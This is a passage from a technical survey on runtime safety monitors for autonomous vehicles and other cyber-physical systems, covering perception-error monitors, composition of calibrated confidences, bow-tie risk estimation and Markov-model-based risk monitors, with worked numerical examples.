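The Monte Carlo monitor works very well, but it has the easiest task, since the simulated car follows almost the same equations as the monitor's model. The two ModelGuard monitors are much weaker. Their Brier scores are close to 0.25, which a monitor would get by always outputting 0.5. The figures for the underwater vehicle are also less certain, because the 3,880 outputs come from only 194 runs, and outputs from the same run resemble one another.

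The conservative setting worked for both verified-region monitors, though it raised the particle filter's expected error from 0.10 to 0.25. It hardly helped the car's dynamics monitor, which became more conservative on average but less conservative in its outputs above 0.9, the ones an operator is most likely to rely on.

A good monitor for one assumption may predict safety poorly. The car's Monte Carlo monitor has a ROC area of 0.987 for predicting whether its own assumption holds but only 0.699 for predicting whether the car is safe, because the car can also fail when the hill is steeper than in the model. Predicting safety therefore requires combining the monitors for the different assumptions.

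### Monitors for learned perception

Some proofs assume that a perception network's error rates lie within certain ranges. Peper and colleagues use recorded data to estimate the probability that this assumption holds. They first treat all possible error rates as equally likely, then update this belief with the observed errors. Finally, they draw random samples from the resulting distribution and calculate the share that falls within the ranges the proof assumes. Suppose a proof allows an error rate of up to 10%, and a network makes 2 errors on 50 independent images. The probability that its true error rate is within the limit is then about 90%. But counting the errors requires knowing the true state in every image, so the method does not work during a mission.

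To detect individual errors during operation, engineers usually train a second, smaller network on recordings with known errors. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors a network that detects road users in laser scans. It uses statistics of the detector's internal activity, such as averages and maxima, to estimate whether the detector has missed anyone in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. The detector missed someone in 918 of 6,019 test frames, or about 15%. The monitor's ROC area was 0.686 when it used one frame at a time and 0.704 when it used four successive frames.

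That is better than guessing but too weak for an alarm. To catch 95% of the frames with a missed road user, the monitor also has to flag 75.9% of the frames without one. It would raise an alarm in almost four fifths of all frames, and only about 18% of the alarms would be correct, compared with 15% if frames were flagged at random. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a low-cost supervisory signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

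Results for cameras vary widely. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) combines internal features from several layers of a detector and reports ROC areas between 0.72 and 0.91, depending on the detector and the dataset. At the thresholds used in the paper, the monitor missed between 3% and 21% of the frames with errors. It missed 21% on the detector and dataset where its ROC area was highest, at 0.91. A simpler monitor with an area of 0.89 missed only 6% on the same detector and dataset, so the monitor with the larger area is not always the better choice at a given threshold.

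It is unclear whether a monitor needs access to the network's internal activity at all. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, compared monitors that read internal features with monitors that use only information available outside the network:

| Task | Internal features | Outputs and vehicle state |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a network's map of the lanes | 0.780 | 0.825 (outputs only) |
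| Errors in a network's planned path | 0.868 | 0.924 |

The numbers are areas under the ROC curve. Adding the internal features to the outputs brought no clear improvement. For the planned path, the definition of an error depends on the path, which the second monitor receives as input, and this could make the comparison unfair. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for other failures, such as touching the edge of the road, where the label depends on information the second monitor does not have. The internal features still did not clearly help.

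Missed objects may be different, since an object that the detector overlooks may not show up in its output at all. In the *TRIM* experiments, a monitor based on the detector's own confidence had a ROC area of 0.436, worse than guessing. But it used only the highest score in each frame, and frames with a missed road user tend to contain more objects and therefore have higher top scores. A monitor that used all of the detector's outputs might do better. In Keser and Knoll's experiments, a monitor trained on the detector's confidence scores came within 0.02 of their own monitor on one dataset but fell short by 0.06 to 0.11 on the other.

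The outputs of such monitors also need calibration before anyone treats them as probabilities. Errors are rare, so Yatbaz and colleagues balanced the training data so that about half the frames contained errors. If a monitor has learned perfectly from balanced data, an output of 0.5 means that the frame gives no evidence either way. The probability of an error in such a frame on the road is the usual 15%, not 50%. Platt scaling on ordinary, unbalanced recordings can correct this, as long as road conditions stay similar to those in the recordings.

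## Combining several confidences into one

Ruchkin and colleagues call their framework for combining the monitors' outputs *confidence composition*. It has three steps:

1. Write a condition that is sufficient for safety as a logical formula over the assumptions.
2. Build a calibrated monitor for each assumption.
3. Combine the monitors' outputs with a function that suits the formula. The result is the confidence that the proof applies.

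### From a formula to a number

If the assumptions are independent, the third step follows the ordinary rules of probability. With m₁ and m₂ for the two outputs, the confidence is

- m₁ · m₂ for "A₁ and A₂"
- 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) for "A₁ or A₂"

In the full pipeline mission, the formula depends on whether the detector reports an obstacle. The monitor can read this report directly, so it uses only the matching half of the formula. Suppose confidence is 0.95 in each of the three assumptions that always matter (A1, A2 and A4) and 0.9 in each assumption about the detector. If the detector reports no obstacle, the proof also depends on A5, and the combined confidence is 0.95³ × 0.9 = 0.77. If it reports an obstacle, the proof depends on A3 and A6 instead of A5, and the combined confidence falls to 0.95³ × 0.9² = 0.69.

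The second figure was calculated as if A3 and A6 were independent, although both concern the same detector. In their position paper, Ruchkin and colleagues warn that the parts of such a formula are in general neither independent nor mutually exclusive, so a monitor cannot simply multiply or add their probabilities. They planned to describe the dependence with correlations, conditional probabilities or copulas, which are functions that combine separate probability distributions into a joint one.

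### Five composition functions

The later framework includes five functions. For outputs of 0.9 and 0.6, they work as follows:

| Function | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Product | m₁ · m₂ | 0.54 |
| Weighted average | w·m₁ + (1 − w)·m₂ | 0.75 if w = 0.5 |
| Power product | m₁ᵃ · m₂ᵇ | 0.73 if a = b = 0.5 |
| Logistic regression | 1 / (1 + exp(−k₀ − k₁m₁ − k₂m₂)) | Depends on the fitted k₀, k₁ and k₂ |
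| Sequential Bayes | Prior odds, multiplied by a likelihood ratio for each output | Depends on the recorded data |

Sequential Bayes treats the outputs as evidence that arrives one piece at a time. Suppose both assumptions held in three quarters of the recorded cases, so the odds start at 3 to 1. If the first monitor outputs 0.9 twice as often when both assumptions hold as when they don't, the odds rise to 6 to 1. If the second monitor outputs 0.6 half as often when they hold as when they don't, the odds fall back to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75.

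The average is a poor choice when a proof needs both assumptions. Two assumptions cannot hold together more often than the less likely one holds alone, so if confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 are correct, the probability that both assumptions hold is at most 0.6, but the average is 0.75. If the second monitor's confidence were 0, meaning that its assumption had certainly failed, the average would be 0.45, whereas the product would be 0. Averaging makes more sense for two monitors that check the same assumption.

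Logistic regression can partly learn how the assumptions depend on each other. But it needs recordings in which engineers know whether the whole condition held, and what it learns may not apply to a mission under different circumstances. Multiplying the confidences requires no parameters to be fitted, so engineers can calibrate each monitor separately and combine their confidences without further data.

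### How the monitors' errors carry over

Real monitors are never perfectly calibrated. Let c₁ and c₂ be the expected calibration errors of two monitors, and v₁ and v₂ the variances of their outputs. For independent assumptions, the framework bounds the expected calibration error of the product by

c₁ + c₂ + c₁c₂ + √(v₁v₂)

With errors of 0.05 and variances of 0.04, this is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.0025 + 0.04 = 0.1425. The last term allows for monitors whose errors tend to be large at the same moments. It stays at 0.04 even if both monitors are perfectly calibrated.

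A stronger independence condition gives a smaller bound. Let a₁ and a₂ be the true probabilities of the two assumptions, each given its own monitor's output. If the probability that both hold, given both outputs, is exactly a₁a₂, then the error of the product is

a₁a₂ − m₁m₂ = a₁(a₂ − m₂) + m₂(a₁ − m₁)

Neither a₁ nor m₂ can exceed 1, so the average size of this error is at most c₁ + c₂, or 0.1 in the example.

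Ruchkin and colleagues also bound the conservative calibration error, the largest overstatement at any output. If this error is 0.05 for each monitor, their bound for the product is 0.3, so an operator who reads a combined confidence of 0.9 could rely on only 0.6. This bound is loose. Under the same stronger condition, the true probability is at least (m₁ − 0.05)(m₂ − 0.05) when both outputs are above 0.05. The gap between this and m₁m₂ is largest when both outputs are 1, where it is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, about a third of their bound.

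The theorems cover only two assumptions, but the full pipeline mission has six. The overstatement calculation extends to any number of assumptions if the independence condition also extends to them. If six monitors each overstate confidence by up to 0.05, their product can overstate it by up to 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26. Small errors in individual monitors can therefore make the combined figure too unreliable for decisions that require high confidence.

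### From the assumptions to safety

An operator wants to know the probability of safety, not the probability that a formula over assumptions is true. Suppose a combined monitor outputs M. Its error as a predictor of safety has two parts:

P(safe | M) − M = [P(A | M) − M] + P(safe and not A | M)

The first part is the monitor's own calibration error. The second part is the probability that the machine is safe even though the assumptions have failed, which cannot be negative.

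Bounding the average error requires both parts to be small, so the model and the assumptions have to be safety-relevant. If the combined monitor has an expected error of c as a predictor of the assumptions, its expected error as a predictor of safety is at most c + e₁ + e₂. Here e₁ and e₂ are the limits introduced earlier on the share of runs that are safe, e₁ among runs that the model cannot produce and e₂ among modelled runs that violate the assumption. Adding the two limits gives a looser bound than necessary. Every run outside the guarantee is of one kind or the other, so the share of these runs that are safe is a weighted average of the two rates and cannot exceed the larger limit. With the measured 6% for the underwater vehicle and a combined error of 0.1425, the bound is 0.1425 + 0.06 = 0.2025.

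Under the conservative bound given earlier, a monitor overstates safety by no more than it overstates the assumptions. This bound does not need e₁ and e₂, because the second part can only add to the probability of safety. The proof still has to be sound, and the formula must include every assumption the proof needs.

### Results for the car and the underwater vehicle

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the framework on 2,002 simulated runs of the hill-climbing car and the 194 runs of the underwater vehicle. In both cases they combined a monitor for the verified region with a ModelGuard monitor for the dynamics. They varied the car's starting position, its sensor noise and the steepness of the hill. (The paper gives a steepness of 0.025, a misprint for 0.0025. At 0.025, gravity could pull the car about 17 times as hard as its engine can push.)

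| | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,002 | 194 |
| Safe when the assumptions failed | 18% | 6% |
| ROC area for safety, better single monitor | 0.699 | 0.796 |
| ROC area for safety, product | 0.784 | 0.821 |

For the car, the product of the two monitors' confidences predicts safety clearly better than either monitor alone. This makes sense because the Monte Carlo monitor covers the starting position and the noise, while the dynamics monitor can react to a different problem, such as a steep hill.

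The gain in ROC area for the underwater vehicle is only 0.025. The standard error of such an area is about 0.03, if we count each run once and assume that about half of the runs ended safely. Testing both monitors on the same runs makes the comparison more precise than that, but the gain could still be due to chance.

Both dynamics monitors were still overconfident after conservative tuning, and multiplying either one's output by the verified-region monitor's output does not remove that overconfidence. When the verified-region monitor's output is near 1, the product is nearly equal to the dynamics monitor's output and so is nearly as overconfident.

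### A shared cause

The independence conditions are hard to satisfy for a real vehicle. According to the position paper, assumptions about different components, such as the forward sonar and the side sonar, can often be expected to be independent. But murky water can blur the images from both sonars.

Suppose the water is murky 20% of the time. The perception assumption for each sonar holds with probability 0.99 in clear water and 0.5 in murky water, and the two are independent once the state of the water is known. Each assumption then holds with probability 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.892 overall. The product is 0.892² = 0.796, but the true probability that both hold is

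0.8 × 0.99² + 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.834

The product is too low here because the failures tend to happen at the same time. For a proof that needs both sonars, this makes the monitor somewhat too cautious.

If the proof needs only one working sonar, the error is dangerous because it overstates safety. The formula for "or" gives a probability of 1 − 0.108² = 0.988 that at least one assumption holds. The true figure is 0.95, so both fail about 5% of the time instead of the calculated 1.2%. Redundant sensors provide much less protection when the same conditions disable them all.

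Even for "and", the product can be too high at particular moments. Suppose the side sonar's monitor outputs 0.99 in clear water and 0.5 in murky water, while the forward sonar's monitor always outputs 0.892. Both are perfectly calibrated. Their product compares with the truth as follows:

| Water | Product | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.883 | 0.980 |
| Murky | 0.446 | 0.250 |

In murky water, the product overstates the probability by almost 0.2. The expected error is 0.8 × 0.097 + 0.2 × 0.196 = 0.117, but the formula for the error bound gives 0 because both calibration errors are zero and the forward sonar's monitor always gives the same output. The bound doesn't apply here because the theorem's independence condition fails. The side sonar's monitor carries information about the forward sonar that the forward sonar's own monitor lacks.

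The underwater experiments may have had a similar problem. A stuck fin violates the dynamics assumption and can also carry the vehicle out of the verified region. The particle filter that monitors the region moves its particles as if the fin worked. Its output is therefore least reliable when the dynamics monitor should give a low confidence, and multiplying the confidences does not correct for this.

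### Combining without independence

Engineers can avoid the independence condition by adding up the probabilities of failure. Whatever the dependence between the assumptions,

P(all assumptions hold) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

If six assumptions each hold with probability 0.98, they all hold with probability at least 0.88, whether or not they are independent. Multiplying the probabilities, which requires independence, gives 0.886. For twenty assumptions, the bound is 0.60 and the product is 0.67. The bound is therefore only slightly lower than the product when there are few assumptions and each is very likely to hold.

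Engineers usually have only statistical bounds on these probabilities. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proves the corresponding rule for such bounds. If each failure probability is at most εⱼ with confidence 1 − δⱼ, the probability that any assumption fails is at most the sum of the εⱼ, with confidence at least 1 minus the sum of the δⱼ. Six bounds, each at 99% confidence, therefore give a combined bound at 94% confidence. The paper concerns software agents, but the proof applies to any set of events.

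All the bounds must refer to the same operating conditions. In the murky-water example, adding the failure probabilities gives a bound of 0.892 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.392 at a moment when the true probability is 0.25, because 0.892 is an average over clear and murky water. The rule is valid for dependent assumptions, but not for monitors that use different information.

*ScenicProver* (2025), a framework that combines evidence about the components of a learning-enabled system, still assumes independence, but between the procedures that verify the components. These procedures calculate lower bounds on the probability that each component meets its specification. Engineers can make them nearly independent by running separate simulations for each bound, but they have no such control over whether murky water disables two sonars at once.

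### Putting the shared cause into the model

In the murky-water example, multiplying the two monitors' outputs gives the true probability if both monitors take account of the water. Each then outputs 0.99 in clear water and 0.5 in murky water, so the products are 0.98 and 0.25. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that a simplified risk calculation may be inaccurate if several probabilities depend on a common variable. A *Bayesian network* can include that variable. It is a diagram of causes and effects in which each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values.

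*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) presents such a network for the obstacle detector of a self-parking car. The analysis starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and traces it back to measurable conditions, including fog, rain, lighting and speed. Fog, for example, has five levels, the densest with visibility below 60 metres. During operation, the car enters the measured conditions into the network, which also contains evidence about the detector's training data and robustness. The output is a distribution with an expected value and a variance. The example covers only one component, but a node for fog could also feed into the assumptions about other sensors.

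*CUBICS* divides the conditions of operation into separate situations instead, such as rain with strong wind at night. For each situation it keeps an *opinion* about whether a component works correctly. With r successes, f failures and a prior weight of 2, the opinion consists of

- belief r / (r + f + 2)
- disbelief f / (r + f + 2)
- uncertainty 2 / (r + f + 2)

Eighteen successes and two failures give a belief of 0.82 and an uncertainty of 0.09. With ten times as much data and the same success rate, the uncertainty falls to 0.01. A single confidence value does not show how much evidence is behind it. The method calculates an overall figure by weighting each situation by how likely it is.

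*CUBICS* multiplies the opinions about rain, wind and time of day as if they were independent, although storms bring rain and wind together. Engineers could reduce this problem by treating the weather as one variable with more values. The paper evaluates single components and leaves combining them to future work.

A simpler remedy is to calibrate the combined output again. In the murky-water example, engineers could learn from recordings that a product of 0.883 corresponds to a true probability of 0.98, and a product of 0.446 to 0.25, and correct both values without modelling the water. The correction would remain valid only while the mix of conditions that produces each output stayed the same.

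*Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (2022) offers a similar choice for monitors that predict robustness, the signed distance to a violation. Each monitor outputs an interval that should contain the true robustness with a stated probability. To monitor whether two requirements both hold, engineers can take the union of their intervals, which needs no new data. The combined robustness is the smaller of the two values, so the union contains it whenever each interval contains its true value. They can also construct an interval for the combined requirement and calibrate it on new data. A monitor trained specifically for the combined requirement would be more accurate, but engineers would have to train a new one for each combination.

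### Combining safety barriers

*ReSonAte*, by Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, combines the failure probabilities of a system's safety measures without requiring a proof. It uses *bow-tie diagrams*, which safety engineers draw to trace how a threat can lead to an accident. Threats are on the left, a "top event" in the center marks the loss of control, and consequences are on the right. Barriers between them can interrupt the chain.

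The main example is a simulated car in city traffic. The threats are pedestrians crossing the road and vehicles in the car's path. The first barrier is the learned controller, which should slow the car in time. If it does not, the car approaches the obstruction at an unsafe speed, which is the top event. The second barrier is an automatic emergency brake that uses radar. If the brake also fails, the car collides with the obstruction.

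Let R be the frequency of a threat, and let b₁ and b₂ be the probabilities that the two barriers work in the current conditions. The rate of collisions is then

λ = R · (1 − b₁) · (1 − b₂)

and the probability of at least one collision within a time t is 1 − e^(−λt). With several threats, the rates add up.

Suppose one vehicle per minute gets in the way and the controller copes with 40% of them. In the lightest rain, the emergency brake works with probability 0.833, so the collision rate is λ = 0.6 × 0.167 = 0.1 per minute and the probability of a collision within a minute is 9.5%. In the heaviest rain, the brake works with probability 0.056, so the rate rises to 0.57 per minute and the probability to 43%.

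To estimate these probabilities, Hartsell and colleagues simulated scenes with only one threat and counted how often it led to the top event. The controller's success depends on seven variables: blur and occlusion for each of three cameras, and the output of a monitor for unusual images. The six yes-or-no variables alone have 64 combinations, so the 300 simulated scenes would provide fewer than five examples of each. The team therefore estimated the effect of each variable separately and combined the effects. For two variables s₁ and s₂, the simplified formula is

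P(b | s₁, s₂) = P(b | s₁) · P(b | s₂) / P(b)

The formula assumes that the variables are independent both overall and among the cases where the barrier works. If these assumptions do not fit the data, it can give a probability above 1. For example, if the overall success rate is 0.5 and the rate is 0.8 under each of two favourable conditions, the formula gives 1.28.

Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities also requires that the barriers share no cause of failure beyond the conditions already in the model. Rain, for example, can affect both cameras and radar. The brake's success rate depends explicitly on rain, but the controller's depends on it only through the image monitors. The team trained the unusual-image monitor on both clear and rainy scenes, so it may hardly react to rain.

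The estimates nevertheless followed the changing conditions. Across 608 simulated scenes, Hartsell and colleagues compared them with a constant rate of 0.829 collisions per minute. This was the average observed in those scenes, and therefore the constant rate that fits them best. The changing estimates fit clearly better, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7 for the constant rate (higher is better).

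The estimates were too high in the most dangerous scenes. A straight line fitted to all the results gives about 1.8 collisions where the estimate is 3. A line fitted only to estimates up to 1 has a slope of 0.85, fairly close to the ideal of 1. Calculating the risk took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs increased the time per control cycle from 24 to 217 milliseconds.

Hartsell and colleagues also applied the method to an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. In one simulated run, a thruster's efficiency dropped to 60% and the estimated probability of a collision rose to 0.25. After the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters, the estimate fell to 0.15. Hartsell and colleagues call these results preliminary, and one run is not enough to tell whether the probabilities are correct.

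A well-developed system provides very little data on failed barriers, unlike a car that crashes almost once a minute. In *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022) therefore search deliberately for dangerous scenes. Their two search methods use earlier results to choose the next scene, and 83% and 92% of the scenes they chose were high-risk, compared with 56% to 71% for three standard methods. But the risk score is the sum of the *ReSonAte* estimate and a score for traffic violations, such as running a red light, so the search may miss scenes whose danger *ReSonAte* underestimates.

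*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) includes runtime monitoring among the barriers in a bow-tie diagram, along with switching to another controller and emergency braking. In its example, the barriers reduce the risk of an accident from medium to low, and engineers compare the system's record in operation with that low rating as a baseline.

A bow-tie calculation can estimate how likely an accident is after a component has failed, whereas confidence composition estimates only whether the proof still applies. But the bow-tie calculation needs data on how often the barriers fail, and it isn't backed by a proof. *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023) keeps a verified model but uses it to calculate the probability of safety directly from the machine's estimated state.

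## Estimating the risk of a violation directly

A monitor can also directly estimate the probability that the machine will violate its safety property within a stated time. Working through all possible futures takes far too long while the machine is moving, so Cleaveland and colleagues calculate the probability of a violation from every possible state at design time and store the results in a table. During operation, the monitor estimates the current state and averages the matching entries.

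### A table computed in advance

They tested the method on two simulated water tanks, each with a capacity of 100 units. Each tank loses 4.3 units per step, and a shared supply can add 13.5 units per step to one tank at a time. A tank requests water when its estimated level drops below 10 and stops when it reaches 90. The sensors are noisy, and occasionally one reads 0 or 100 regardless of the true level. The tanks are safe if neither runs empty or overflows within the next ten steps.

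To build the model, the team simulated 100 runs and counted how often the estimated level differed from the true one by each amount. They then divided the levels into intervals one unit wide. If a tank receives no water, a level between 50 and 51 drops to between 45.7 and 46.7, so the new level may fall in either of two intervals. The model allows both without assigning a probability to either. PRISM, the program from the taxiing example, then calculates the lowest probability of safety across all possible choices between such intervals.

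The 101 levels for each tank and 5 combinations of control commands give 101 × 101 × 5 = 51,005 starting points. Checking them all took about 24 hours on a large server. A third tank would multiply the number of starting points by at least 101, so checking them on the same server would take more than three months even if each check took no longer.

Let G(s, u) be the table's probability of safety for state s and command u, and let b(s) be the probability that the state estimator assigns to s. The monitor outputs

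Σₛ b(s) · G(s, u)

Suppose the estimator puts a tank's level at 88 with probability 0.6, at 92 with probability 0.3 and at 96 with probability 0.1, and the table's entries for these levels are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.6. The monitor outputs 0.594 + 0.285 + 0.06 = 0.939, a risk of about 6%. A simpler version looks up only the average level, 90. If the entry for 90 is 0.98, the risk comes out at 2%, which is lower because this version does not account for the chance that the tank is nearly full.

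### Conditions for a conservative estimate

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the averaged output never overstates the probability of safety if three conditions hold:

- The model is conservative, meaning that no entry in the table exceeds the real probability of safety for that state and command.
- The state estimator is calibrated, so that a state to which it gives probability 0.3 is the true one in 30% of such cases.
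- Once the true state is known, the monitor's output gives no further information about safety.

The proof is short. Among the cases where the monitor outputs p,

P(safe | output p) = Σₛ P(safe | s) · b(s) ≥ Σₛ G(s, u) · b(s) = p

The third condition lets the first factor depend only on the state, the second condition supplies b(s), and the first condition gives the inequality. Strictly, the proof needs the state probabilities to be correct among all cases with the same output. The paper's definition of calibration is weaker because it covers only one state at a time.

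The model only partly meets the first condition. Its intervals cover every movement of the real tanks, but its perception errors come from simulated runs and describe average behaviour. The team therefore expects the model to be conservative but cannot prove that it is.

They checked the method on 500 new runs of 50 steps each, and 74 of the runs ended with an empty or overflowing tank. For comparison, they included a monitor that looks up the true state, which no real monitor could know. "Overstatement" in this table is the part of the expected calibration error that comes from overconfident outputs.

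| Monitor looks up | Expected calibration error | Overstatement | Brier score | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimated state | 0.0157 | 0.0082 | 0.0292 | 0.828 |
| All likely states | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | 0.0275 | 0.867 |
| True state | 0.0129 | 0.0046 | 0.0273 | 0.870 |

The calibration errors are very small, but failures were rare. If the ten estimates before each of the 74 failures count as unsafe, about 3% of the 25,000 estimates are unsafe. A monitor that always reported a 97% chance of safety would then also have a Brier score of about 0.03. The ROC areas are better evidence that the monitor can tell dangerous moments from safe ones.

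Averaging over all likely states worked almost as well as knowing the true state. The team suspects that the spread of the estimate also indicates how well the estimator will perform over the next few steps. This is plausible because the controller acts on the estimate, so two tanks with the same true level can receive different commands. If the team is right, the monitor's output gives information beyond the true state, which violates the third condition of the proof. Any such violation did no visible harm in this experiment, since the average overstatement stayed below 0.001.

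### Models with open choices

The water tanks already had a state estimator. Without one, the monitor must infer the likely states from the model and the observations. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) explains that this is harder when the model leaves some choices open. A *Markov decision process* is a Markov chain in which some steps offer several actions, each with its own probabilities for the next state, and the model does not determine which action occurs.

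In one example, an aircraft is about to land while a maintenance vehicle waits beside the runway. Engineers may know how often the camera misjudges the vehicle's position, but they rarely have data on how its driver will behave. The model therefore assigns probabilities to the camera's errors but not to the driver's decisions. The monitor receives only the sequence of positions the camera reports.

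If the driver's behaviour had known probabilities, the monitor could use Bayes' theorem. Suppose the vehicle stays beside the runway or drives onto it with probability 1/2 each. The camera reports "on the runway" with probability 1/3 if the vehicle is beside the runway and 3/4 if it is on it. After such a report, the two possibilities have weights of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 and 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, so the vehicle is on the runway with probability 9/13. The list of probabilities for all states is called a *belief*, and the monitor updates it after every observation.

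With open choices, each possible way of deciding leads to a different belief. The monitor must be cautious, so it reports the highest risk that any of them gives. If r(s) is the risk in state s and z the observations so far, this is

R(z) = max over all ways of deciding of Σₛ P(s | z) · r(s)

The number of beliefs can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Junges, Torfah and Seshia construct a process that enters one of n compartments, each with probability 1/n. Every compartment has a low state and a high state. The open choices determine which of the two the process occupies in each compartment, and the observations do not reveal it. The process has 2n + 1 states, including the starting state, but each of the 2ⁿ combinations of low and high is a separate belief. For n = 30, there are 61 states and more than a billion beliefs.

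The monitor can discard any belief that is a mixture of others, because a mixture never has the highest risk, but none of the 2ⁿ beliefs in this example is a mixture. The monitor also can't keep only the most dangerous beliefs, since the next observation may make a seemingly harmless one the most dangerous. Rounding small probabilities down to zero doesn't work either. If the next observation is possible only in a state whose probability was rounded to zero, the monitor would treat that observation as impossible.

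Junges and colleagues avoid tracking beliefs by turning the question into a standard problem:

1. Make one copy of the model's states for each observation received so far, so that every step leads from one copy to the next.
2. From each state s in the last copy, add a step to a new state called "violation" with probability r(s), and to another called "no violation" otherwise.
3. If a state does not match the observation received at that time, send the process back to the start.
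4. Calculate the highest probability of reaching "violation" under any choice of actions.

The third step has the same effect as repeating an experiment and ignoring every attempt that does not produce the actual observations. The result equals R(z). The time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the number of observations, but the memory needed grows with every observation.

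They compared both methods on sequences of 100 observations, with a limit of one second for each answer. The number of states did not predict difficulty well. Belief tracking with mixtures removed handled all 50 test sequences in a robot navigation problem with 377,101 states, but only one in another with 2,161 states, because far more states were compatible with the observations in the smaller problem. The copying method handled 49 and 50 sequences respectively, but it can become too slow on long sequences. On the largest airport model, with an exact solver, it stayed within the time limit on all 50 sequences of 100 observations but on only 11 of the 50 sequences of 500. A faster solver completed all 50 of the longer sequences but failed on 14 of the 50 sequences of 100 observations in the smaller navigation problem.

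### Intervals for unknown probabilities

Engineers seldom know the probabilities in such a model exactly. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026) start from a *hidden Markov model*, a Markov chain whose states the monitor cannot observe directly, and replace each probability with an interval. The intervals define a family of models, and the monitor reports the highest risk that any of them gives for the observations. If the true model belongs to the family, the reported risk is never lower than the risk under the true model.

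A small example from the paper has three states. The machine starts in s₀, where the monitor sees blue. It then moves to s₁ with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, or to s₂ with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The monitor sees orange in both of these states, but only s₂ is unsafe. The risk is the probability of being in s₂ now or after one more step, which gives

- r(s₀) = 0.3, the upper end of the interval
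- r(s₁) = 0, because s₁ does not lead directly to s₂
- r(s₂) = 1

Suppose the monitor has seen blue and then orange. The colour does not help to distinguish s₁ from s₂, so if q is the probability of moving from s₀ to s₂, the risk is

(1 − q) · 0 + q · 1 = q

The risk is 0.3 in the worst case and 0.1 in the best case. Suppose the machine returns from s₁ to s₀ half the time and otherwise stays, and that it never leaves s₂. If the third observation is orange again, the weights of s₁ and s₂ are 0.5(1 − q) and q, so the risk becomes q / (0.5 + 0.5q), which is 0.46 for q = 0.3 and 0.18 for q = 0.1. A second orange makes s₂ more likely because the machine might have left s₁ by then. If the third observation is blue instead, the machine must be back in s₀, and the worst-case risk is 0.3 again.

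In larger models the monitor cannot try every value in every interval, so it treats the value in each interval as an open choice. This turns the model into a Markov decision process, to which the monitor then applies the copying method.

### Learning the intervals

Skurka and colleagues learn the intervals from simulated runs in which the true states are known. Engineers have to specify the states and the possible transitions beforehand, for instance from physics. Every interval starts out wide and has a *strength* n, roughly the number of earlier samples it counts for. If the machine visits a state N times and takes a particular transition k times, each end of that transition's interval moves to

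(n · old value + k) / (n + N)

An interval from 0.1 to 0.9 with a strength of 10 becomes 0.30 to 0.57 after 8 transitions in 20 visits. Each interval actually has two strengths, and the method uses the smaller one when the new frequencies fall outside the current intervals, so that surprising data have more influence.

The intervals shrink to the true probabilities as the data grows without limit, but an interval computed from limited data may not contain the true probability. If the true probability in this example is 0.6, the machine makes the transition on 8 or fewer of 20 visits about 6% of the time, and an interval ending at 0.57 then lies below the true value. In that case, the true model is outside the family and the monitor may understate the risk. The method does not bound how often this happens.

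The intervals for states that the machine rarely visits stay wide for a long time. The team therefore calculates the best-case and worst-case risk for a set of observation sequences. When the gap between the two is too large for a sequence, they simulate more runs from the states that the sequence could have led to. This requires a simulator that can start from any state. On a simplified navigation problem, the monitor's average distance from the ideal monitor fell to 0.047, compared with 0.075 for ordinary sampling with the same amount of data. On an airport model, the distance fell only from 0.014 to 0.012.

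The ideal monitor in these comparisons uses the exact model but receives only the observations. In one navigation problem, a monitor with single learned probabilities estimated a lower risk than the ideal monitor for almost half of the sequences, though the gap was usually small. The interval monitor almost never underestimated the risk in this way, but it raised more false alarms. The difference matters most in rarely visited parts of a model. In an example constructed to include such parts, the monitor with single probabilities rated some highly dangerous sequences as low-risk.

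### Comparison with monitors that use no model

Skurka's team also trained two monitors that predict the risk from the observations without a model. One uses regression, and the other a neural network with conformal prediction, a statistical method for bounding prediction errors. The table gives the shares of missed dangers and false alarms, averaged over all alarm thresholds from 0 to 1.

| Monitor | Airport: missed | Airport: false alarms | Board game: missed | Board game: false alarms |
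|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.725 | 0.164 | 0.689 | 0.043 |
| Learned intervals | 0.713 | 0.174 | 0.671 | 0.053 |
| Regression | 0.748 | 0.165 | 0.866 | 0.063 |
| Neural network | 0.383 | 0.503 | 0.506 | 0.493 |

Even the ideal monitor misses most dangers on this measure because many of the thresholds are far too high for a practical alarm, so the other monitors are best judged by how close they come to it. The interval monitor stays close in both problems and errs on the side of caution. Regression does nearly as well in the airport problem but much worse in the board game, a version of snakes and ladders in which the learners did not have all of the state variables. The neural network misses fewer dangers but raises false alarms in about half of the safe cases.

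The comparison somewhat favours the model. Its learner knew which states and transitions were possible and saw the true states during training. The neural method was designed for systems without random dynamics, which the paper gives as the likely reason for the method's poor results. Regression is also far faster, taking 0.003 milliseconds per estimate in one test, compared with 20 milliseconds for the intervals.

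The approach does not yet work on larger problems. On an airport model with 10,760 states, every learned monitor was far from the ideal one. On another with 21,520 states, the experiment did not finish within twelve hours.

### Predicting safety from camera images

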